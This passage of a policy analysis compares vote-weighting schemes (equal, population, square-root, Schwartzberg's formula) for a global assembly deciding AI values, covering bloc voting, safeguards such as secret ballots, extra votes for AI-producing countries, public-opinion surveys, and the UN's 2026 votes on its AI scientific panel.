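| United States | 0.52 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| France | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| Tuvalu | 0.52 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| EU (27 states) | 14.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Africa (54 states) | 28.0 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 17.0 |
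| Small island states (37) | 19.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

Africa's population of 1,585 million is a 2026 estimate from *All countries*, published by the French demographic institute INED. The island group consists of the 37 UN members that the UN classes as small island developing states. They have about 69 million people, half of whom live in Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Six of the 37 are African and so belong to both groups.

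### Who gains under each scheme

China does best under strict proportionality, which counts only population, and the United States does best under Schwartzberg's formula. Together they would have about a fifth of the votes under either scheme, but the United States would hold a fifth of that total under strict proportionality and about two-fifths under Schwartzberg's formula. Moving from the first scheme to the second would cut China's share of all votes by a third and almost double the American share.

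Their interests are closer if strict proportionality is ruled out. Both countries have more votes under Schwartzberg's formula than under an equal average of population and UN membership, so each could support adding an economic term to that average, although China would still prefer population alone.

Of the schemes, strict proportionality benefits India most, multiplying its General Assembly share by 34. Among the alternatives to equal votes, the square-root scheme gives India the least, about a quarter of its proportional share, but China loses just as heavily under it. An economic term weakens India relative to China, since the two have almost the same population but China had three times India's share of world GDP in 2017. Under Schwartzberg's formula, India would have about 69% of China's votes, a gap that more recent GDP figures would narrow somewhat but probably not close. Under the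 three other unequal schemes, India would have slightly more votes than China.

The groups of smaller countries also differ in which scheme benefits them most. Equal votes suit the island states and the EU, whereas Africa does slightly better under square-root weights because it has many medium-sized countries. Schwartzberg's formula is Africa's worst option, since the continent had only 4% of world GDP.

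Africa's population is growing by 2.2% a year, according to INED, while the world's is growing by about 0.8%. If both rates hold for ten years, Africa's proportional share of seats will rise from 19% to about 22%. A treaty that fixed seats according to today's populations would underrepresent African countries more each year it stayed in force.

### Where advanced AI comes from

The United States and China produce most of the world's advanced AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a list compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, American institutions contributed to 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones to 30. South Korea had five, while Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each.

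These figures are a rough guide to who produces the most capable systems. Epoch selects models by hand, using criteria such as whether they advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations, and counts a model with authors in two countries for both. In early 2026, the United States and China were closer in the quality of their models than in the number. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% that March, though developers in both countries have released stronger models since.

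Computing power, or *compute*, is far more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Other estimates put China's share lower or higher, depending on what they measure:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch thinks could make up roughly a third of China's total.
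- China had 15% of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters in May 2025, and the United States had about three-quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

The United States leads by a wide margin on every measure, yet no scheme in the table gives it more votes than China. The next table totals the votes of the AI-producing countries, first for the two leaders and then for all six UN members that Stanford HAI lists. Hong Kong is counted as part of China.

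| Scheme | United States and China | With South Korea, Canada, France and the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Population | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| 800 seats, two base seats each | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| Square root | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Schwartzberg's formula (2017 GDP) | 19.7% | 24.4% |

Even voting together, the six would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a two-thirds decision, so they would need allies. The United States and China might also well be on opposite sides.

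The table also leaves out Taiwan, on which both countries depend. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. Taiwan is not a UN member, so its people would have no delegates of their own under any scheme that allocates votes to UN members.

### Delegates who vote on instruction

A delegation's votes give influence to whoever decides how the delegates vote. Voters and parties can pressure an Indian or American delegate, but she can defy them and risk losing the next election. China's delegates could not easily defy a government that had chosen them, so its seats might represent its leaders rather than its people.

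Citizens and their governments could disagree sharply about AI values. For example, a Chinese user might want an AI system to answer questions about her government's mistakes, while her government might want it to refuse. Counting her toward China's seats would then strengthen the position she opposes.

A bloc's effect depends on how evenly the other delegates divide. Suppose an assembly has 800 members, a decision needs 401 votes, and China's 73 delegates all vote the same way while the others vote individually. China then decides the result whenever between 328 and 400 of the other 727 delegates vote yes.

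| Scheme | China's seats out of 800 | Support among the other delegates at which China decides |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 136 | 40% to 60% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 92 | 44% to 56% |
| Two base seats each | 73 | 45% to 55% |
| Square root | 36 | 48% to 52% |

India would have more delegates than China under three of these four schemes, but the Indian delegates would probably be divided. The American delegates would probably be divided too, since the two main American parties disagree about so much, though they might vote together against a rule that threatened the country's AI companies.

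The UNPA Campaign is more optimistic. In *If universal membership is envisioned, what influence would non-democratic states have?*, it expects most delegates to come from democratic states and concludes that the assembly's "democratic character" could be ensured. But a majority whose delegates vote independently may not outvote a disciplined minority. If electoral democracies held 56.9% of the seats, the lower end of Bummel's estimates, an assembly of 800 would have 345 delegates from other states. If these all voted together, they would need only 56 of the 455 delegates from democracies to win. At the upper end, 67.1%, they would need 138 of 537.

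Undemocratic governments have many conflicts with one another, so they would rarely vote as a bloc. But they are more likely to do so on some questions about AI than on most other subjects, because governments that disagree about trade or borders may still all want AI systems to avoid criticising them.

### Testing the safeguards

The UNPA Campaign suggests secret ballots, seating by political group, a ban on recalling delegates, and a ban on governments tracking delegates' votes. It would also bar governments from appointing delegates directly. Countries without free elections could still take part if their parliaments chose the delegates and included opposition factions in the choice.

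Secret ballots are probably the most useful of these measures. A government can't punish a delegate for a vote it can't identify. Secrecy also makes bribery by another government or an AI company harder, because a delegate can't prove she voted as promised. The assembly has to stop delegates from photographing their ballots, since a government could otherwise demand the photograph.

Secret ballots would seriously weaken accountability in democracies. Indian voters, for example, could not find out how their delegates had voted on AI values, so they could not hold them to account at the next election. The assembly could use secret ballots only for delegates from unfree countries, but someone would have to decide which countries are unfree. Publishing the other delegates' votes would also reveal how the secret voters had voted as a group. If China supplied most of that group, its government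 might be able to tell that some of its delegates had disobeyed, though not which ones.

A secret ballot also does not affect who becomes a delegate. China's national legislature has no real opposition faction to include, because its eight minor parties accept the leadership of the Communist Party. The Communist Party could follow the campaign's rules and still send only people it trusted, who might vote together without being instructed to.

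The ban on recalling delegates protects them only until their term ends. A delegate from an authoritarian state then returns to a country where the government can affect her career and her family. If she expects to go home, her government may be able to influence her without recalling her.

Seating delegates by political group should encourage them to work with people from other countries, but a large national delegation could exploit this arrangement. Under Bummel's plan, China's 73 delegates could form a recognised group with just one ally from each of two other regions. This group would meet the rules for a transnational group but vote as a national bloc. It could also expect about 9% of committee places, because the plan fills committees according to group strength.

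The UNPA Campaign also suggests that the assembly might judge the independence of its own members. This addresses how governments choose their delegates, but a hostile majority could use it to exclude opponents. A government's private instructions are also hard to prove. It would be safer to leave such cases to judges, and Bummel assigns disputes over delegates' credentials to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court.

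Together, these safeguards would probably weaken a bloc without breaking it up. If they allowed a quarter of China's 73 delegates to vote as they liked, the remaining 55 would still decide any question on which support among the others was between 46% and 54%. That is a modest improvement on the range of 45% to 55% when all 73 vote together, and the safeguards would also make everyone else somewhat less accountable.

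These safeguards have no purpose where governments cast the votes themselves, as in a General Assembly with Schwartzberg's weights. India's government would then cast its 7.9% as a single bloc, just as China's would cast its 11.5%.

### Votes without control

Even if every delegate were independent, the assembly would not control any AI systems. It could decide, for example, that AI systems should refuse to help with mass surveillance, but it would be up to developers to change their models, and an advisory UNPA could only try to persuade them.

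Bummel's parliament would have more authority. It could pass framework directives, which national parliaments must turn into law by a deadline, and regulations that apply directly to states, individuals and other entities, presumably including companies. The International Court of Justice could rule that a state had failed to meet its obligations. But member states and their administrations would still be largely responsible for carrying out the laws. A world parliament therefore couldn't guarantee that a developer in California would change its models, because that would depend on the developer's willingness or on enforcement by American authorities.

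### Whether AI producers should have extra votes

One response is to give AI-producing countries more votes in the hope that they will then accept the results. Bummel's plan could accommodate this because it lets the required majorities vary by subject. He suggests, for instance, that votes on climate change might take carbon dioxide emissions into account. He does not propose a similar factor for AI, but the same reasoning applies fairly easily. The countries that would have to carry out a decision know more about the burdens it would impose, and they may be more willing to carry it out if they helped make it.

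Compute would be the obvious factor to use. If a decision needed the support of countries with two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the United States, with 72%, could meet the threshold alone and block any decision it opposed. The same would be true under a simple majority. This conflicts with the plan's aim that no single country should be able to block a decision. Counting notable models instead would not solve the problem, since American institutions contributed to 50 of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

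A milder version would add compute to Schwartzberg's formula as a fourth equal term. With the 2026 populations, the 2017 GDP shares and Epoch's estimate of compute, the United States would have

(4.20 + 19.98 + 0.52 + 72) / 4 = 24.2%.

Extra weight for "AI producers" would go almost entirely to one country. China's share would be 11.1%, slightly less than without the new term, and India's would fall from 7.9% to about 6%, assuming its share of compute is very small.

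The United States also seems unlikely to comply more readily, since it would have 24.2% of the votes and could still lose. The extra votes might let American delegates change a rule enough to make it acceptable when the vote is close.

A more basic problem is that a country's delegates would hold the votes, while private companies control most of the models. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The companies could ignore a rule the delegates agreed to, and the American government might have no law to enforce it. According to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, federal AI policy has shifted towards deregulation, even as state legislatures have passed a record number of bills.

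The link between votes and compliance is probably stronger in China, where the government has more control over both the delegates and the companies. This is a problem for the argument, because it works best for China, whose delegates are least likely to represent its people, and less well for the country with most of the compute.

The main argument against giving AI producers extra votes is that they already have a great deal of power, which extra votes would count a second time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic produced about half of the notable models of 2025. These companies decide how their systems behave whether or not an assembly meets, and their home governments can refuse to enforce its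 decisions.

A vote in the assembly might be Nigeria's or Tuvalu's only formal say in AI values. Weighting votes by who designs AI systems would reproduce the distribution of influence the assembly was supposed to correct.

Supporters of extra votes for producers can reply that a weaker rule that developers follow may do Nigerians more good than a stronger one that developers ignore. This is a good reason to consult developers before a vote and to settle for less than the majority would like. It doesn't follow that the producers need more votes, because the majority can compromise without giving away any votes.

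Other countries also have some means of making developers comply. India, the EU and Africa together have about 3.5 billion people, or 42% of the world's population. If they admitted only AI systems that followed the assembly's decisions, developers would have to comply or lose a very large market. The threat is weaker than the population figures suggest, since a country that relies on foreign AI systems might suffer more from a ban than the developer would. A ban would also have little effect on models that anyone can download and modify, and extra votes for the producers' home countries would not control these models either. Stanford HAI reports that unrestricted release of this kind was the second most common way to publish a notable model in 2025.

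Non-voting delegates would be a better way to use AI developers' knowledge and protect them from unfair rules. Bummel would have the parliament elect three special delegates each for indigenous peoples, children and youth, and local authorities. These delegates could take part in debates and committees but not vote, and the parliament could add other groups. Delegates for AI developers could warn that a proposed rule was technically unworkable, but they would have no vote to use against rules whose values they disliked. They would still be lobbying, but in public, where lobbying is easier to scrutinise.

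The same plan forbids global regulation that puts a member state at an "excessive and unjustified disadvantage", and it lets courts review regulations on that ground. This could matter a good deal for AI, because the burden of almost any rule would fall mainly on the United States and China. Judges would have to decide when that disadvantage was justified. An arbitrary ban on one company's product should fail, but a safety rule that applied to every developer should probably stand, even if most of the developers were American.

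Even with these protections, a government that understood a decision and had the means to apply it could still refuse under any of the five schemes because it disagreed. The only voting rule that would prevent this conflict is a veto for AI producers, which would leave them as free to choose AI values as they are without a parliament.

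## Whether different weights would change decisions about AI values

Reweighting votes changes the result only if the countries that gain weight hold different views from those that lose it. If support for a proposal is 55% in every country, it gets 55% under every scheme.

### When weights matter

Suppose country i has a share wᵢ of the votes and a fraction sᵢ of its delegates support a proposal. Total support is then

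Σ wᵢsᵢ.

If the assembly replaces each wᵢ with a new weight w′ᵢ, the total changes by

Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)sᵢ.

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the gains and losses cancel if support sᵢ is the same in every country. Moving from population to square-root weights shifts votes from the largest countries to smaller ones, so the result changes only if support varies with country size.

India and China together have 34.8% of the votes under population weights and 9.1% under square-root weights. Suppose 65% of their delegates support a rule about AI and 45% of everyone else's do. The total falls by

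20 × (0.348 − 0.091) ≈ 5.1 points.

| Scheme | Joint share of India and China | Total support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 34.8% | 52.0% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 19.4% | 48.9% |
| 800 seats, two base seats each | 18.6% | 48.7% |
| Square root | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| Equal votes | 1.0% | 45.2% |

The rule passes by population and fails under every other scheme only because the vote was close. With the same 20-point gap, a rule with 60% support by population would still have about 55% with square-root weights, and it would fail only if the gap were at least about 39 points.

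Support in India and China also needs to differ from the rest in the same direction. If it were 20 points above the rest in India and 20 points below in China, the differences would almost cancel, and the total would be about 45% under both population and square-root weights.

The choice of weights matters much more in a reformed General Assembly, where each country votes as a bloc, than in a parliament whose delegates vote individually. If each government casts all its votes for the majority view at home, India and China vote yes and everyone else votes no. The rule then gets 34.8% of the vote with population weights and 9.1% with square-root weights, a difference of 26 points instead of five. It fails under both, although 52% of the people support it.

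### What people want from AI

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early comparison of countries. It asked online volunteers whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Volunteers in most countries preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries differed mostly in how strong these preferences were. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

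If countries agree on the direction of a preference but not on its strength, a yes-or-no vote can have the same result under any weights, but the weights might change the result of a vote on how much priority to give the young. The volunteers were also a poor sample of their countries, because they chose to take part and many were young men.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, and compared a language model's answers with those of people in each country. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. So a model trained without any vote can match some countries' opinions better than others. But most of the questions were about politics and society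 in general, and the answers don't show what people want AI systems to do.

Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about AI for its 2025 report, *How People Around the World View AI*. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively varied even more, from 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel to 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

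That question is somewhat relevant to a world parliament, since people who trust their own government with AI may see less need for a global rule. The next table shows the answers from these five countries, reweighted as if those countries were the whole world.

| Weights | Trust their own country, all five | Without India |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 53% |
| Square root of population | 72% | 57% |
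| Population | 79% | 57% |

All three schemes produce a majority, but equal weights fall short of two-thirds and the other two exceed it. India accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the totals are within about four points of one another.

These five countries exaggerate the effect, because four of them are at the extremes of Pew's range. Pew also did not survey China, which is a larger problem. Adding China to the five could put the population-weighted total anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how its people answered. That range is wider than the gap between any two schemes in the table, so better data would help more here than refining the formula.

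Even in this group of extremes, most of the disagreement is within countries. Counting each answer as 1 for trust and 0 otherwise, and weighting countries by population, differences between the five countries explain only about 17% of the variance. Americans, for example, were split almost evenly, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it. No set of national weights can settle a disagreement within a country, although it matters a good deal whether the country's delegation reflects both sides.

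Trust in regulators is still a different subject from AI values, such as what a system should refuse to do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which of several AI responses they preferred, and found much more variation in people's preferences than in the responses of 21 leading models. They also released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons between responses. Five countries are too few to show whether preferences vary with country size, and India is the only one with more than 350 million people.

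Global Dialogues, a series of surveys on AI by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, covers many more countries. But each round has only around a thousand participants spread over dozens of countries, which is enough for a rough global average but far too few for national estimates. Neither Pew nor Community Alignment covered any small island state, so the effect of Tuvalu's extra votes on a question about AI values is unknown.

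### The vote on the UN's AI panel

Governments have already voted on AI at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

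The United States objected to the UN's role. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member.

AP reports that China, Russia, many developing countries and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. A recount needs only a lower limit on the supporters' combined weight, so the table counts China and assumes that the other 116 supporters were the countries with the least weight.

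| Count | Against | In favour, at least | In favour as a share of votes cast, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1.0% | 60.6% | 98% |
| Population | 4.3% | 20.4% | 83% |
| Square root of population | 2.6% | 28% | 91% |
| Schwartzberg's formula (2017 GDP) | 8.4% | 31.5% | 79% |

The appointments would have passed under all four, even with a two-thirds requirement. The result is less certain if votes are weighted by GDP alone. By Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's figures for 2017, the United States had 20.0% of world GDP and China 17.0%. If every EU member voted yes, they and China would have had about a third of world GDP, which is well over half of the votes cast but slightly less than two-thirds. Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom together would have made up the difference.

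A lopsided vote like this is a weak test of the schemes, since the United States was the only large country opposed. It does show that different weights would have done little to help the United States, the leading AI producer, which would have lost heavily even under Schwartzberg's formula, the scheme most favourable to it.

### A closer vote in November 2026

A second vote, nine months later, divided governments far more evenly. Russia proposed a resolution on the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the Assembly created at the same time. The Assembly's Second Committee, where each member has one vote, approved the draft by 79 to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда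 при ООН* gives 42. The difference does not affect the result, because abstentions do not count as votes cast.

Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists India, China, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. Mexico also voted in favour, and Russia and its four co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua) presumably did too, which makes 12 of the 79 supporters. EconoTimes reports objections from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the EU, and says that Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway also voted no. If all 27 EU members voted no, these countries account for 36 of the 57 opponents.

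These 48 countries are enough for a rough recount. The shares below are percentages of all votes, and the last column allows for the governments whose votes are unknown.

| Count | 12 supporters | 36 opponents | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 6% | 19% | Passed with 58% of votes cast |
| Population | 44% | 13% | Passes, probably with two-thirds |
| Square root of population | 18% | 18% | Probably passes, two-thirds uncertain |
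| World GDP (2017) | about 31% | about 48% | Almost certainly fails |
| Schwartzberg's formula (2017 GDP) | about 27% | about 27% | Probably passes, but without two-thirds |

The draft would have a majority by population whichever countries the 21 unidentified opponents are. Even if they were the most populous countries whose votes are unknown, the no side would have about 40% of the world's people, less than the 44% in the 12 supporting countries alone. The 21 would need roughly 9% of the world's people to keep the draft below two-thirds by population. Eleven of them may well be the countries, such as South Korea and Ukraine, that joined an EU statement on the panel in February and are not among the 36. Those 11 have only about 1.4% of the world's people.

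The choice of weights would have changed the result. With a simple majority, the draft fails only if votes are weighted by GDP. With a two-thirds majority, it fails if countries have equal votes and probably passes if votes are weighted by population. The same division would have caused trouble for Hudson's Binding Triad, because the United States, Japan and Germany could have blocked a two-thirds majority weighted by contributions.

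The vote fits the formula unusually well, because support varied with countries' size and wealth. India and China were in favour, and most of the rich countries were against. These governments do not always divide this way, and much of the disagreement was about procedure. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU thought the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. The United Kingdom cited the lack of consensus.

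None of these is an objection to a particular AI value. Kommersant reports that the draft also requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, a principle many of the draft's opponents would presumably accept. The EU welcomed the panel in February but opposed a text about it in November, so the details of a proposal can change more votes than any change of weights.

Counting votes by population also treats everyone in a country as agreeing with their government, but the Pew figures suggest that large minorities in some countries would have disagreed whichever way their government voted.

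### How the panel's seats are balanced

The panel does not give countries votes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by UNESCO and the UN's telecommunication agency and digital office. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Guterres called the group "geographically diverse and gender-balanced", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

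Expertise, regional balance and balance between countries at different levels of development are competing aims in such a selection. In their *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 and China asked for a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" process that also ensured regional and academic diversity. Mexico praised the range of technological development among the members' countries.

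The founding resolution allows at most two members of any nationality. The United States, China and Germany each have two, and India has one, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. If the 40 seats were allocated in proportion to population, India and China would each have about seven, the United States about two, and Germany less than half a seat.

A limit of two seats per country on a 40-seat panel caps every country at 5%, which happens to be close to India's square-root share of 4.6%. But the limit doesn't guarantee small states a seat. With three countries holding two seats each, the panel can draw from at most 37 countries, so at least 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it.

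Europe has more seats on the UN's 40-member AI panel than it would get if seats were allocated by population or equally among states. InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026) counts 12 European members, including one from Russia and one from Turkey. Europe thus has 30% of the panel, but about 10% of the world's people and 23% of the UN's member states. One likely reason is the limit on members per country, which helps a region with many medium-sized countries and strong universities, much as degressive formulas do.

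Whether a different allocation of seats matters depends on what the panel does. If it only summarises evidence, a German and a Nigerian expert should often reach the same conclusions. Even then, members' values affect which risks they choose to study and how serious they think a harm must be to deserve attention. China wanted the panel to treat *capacity-building*, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a core issue, which is partly a claim about priorities. A panel with seven Indian members might give more space to capacity-building, although members who serve in a personal capacity need not share their government's view.

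The panel's decision rule could matter as much as its membership. After the vote in February, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. If the panel writes by consensus, one determined member can weaken a sentence that the other 39 support. If it allows conclusions by majority vote, the balance of seats matters more.

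### How the Global Dialogue reaches conclusions

Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside existing UN conferences in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Each meeting includes a plenary session, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions. The plenary session is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

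The Dialogue does not take weighted votes, and normally takes no votes at all. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions, and the co-chairs of the second meeting are to hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. Agreement of this kind works roughly like a quota of 100%. At that quota, a country's weight does not affect its voting power, because any country can block a decision. India and Tuvalu would have equal power whether votes were equal, proportional to population or proportional to the square root of population.

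In practice, states would not be equally powerful. A small state that holds out alone faces pressure from everyone else, while a large one can often wait for the text to change. The people who draft the text also gain influence. The co-chairs in February 2026 were El Salvador and Estonia, which together have less than 0.1% of the world's population. They choose which of two days' arguments go into the summary, though they can't impose a conclusion on anyone.

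Attendance is a more basic limit on a country's influence. According to EconoTimes, Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. A government that cannot afford to send experts to New York will have little effect on the text under any voting rule, and paying for their travel would probably increase its influence more than a larger share of the votes would.
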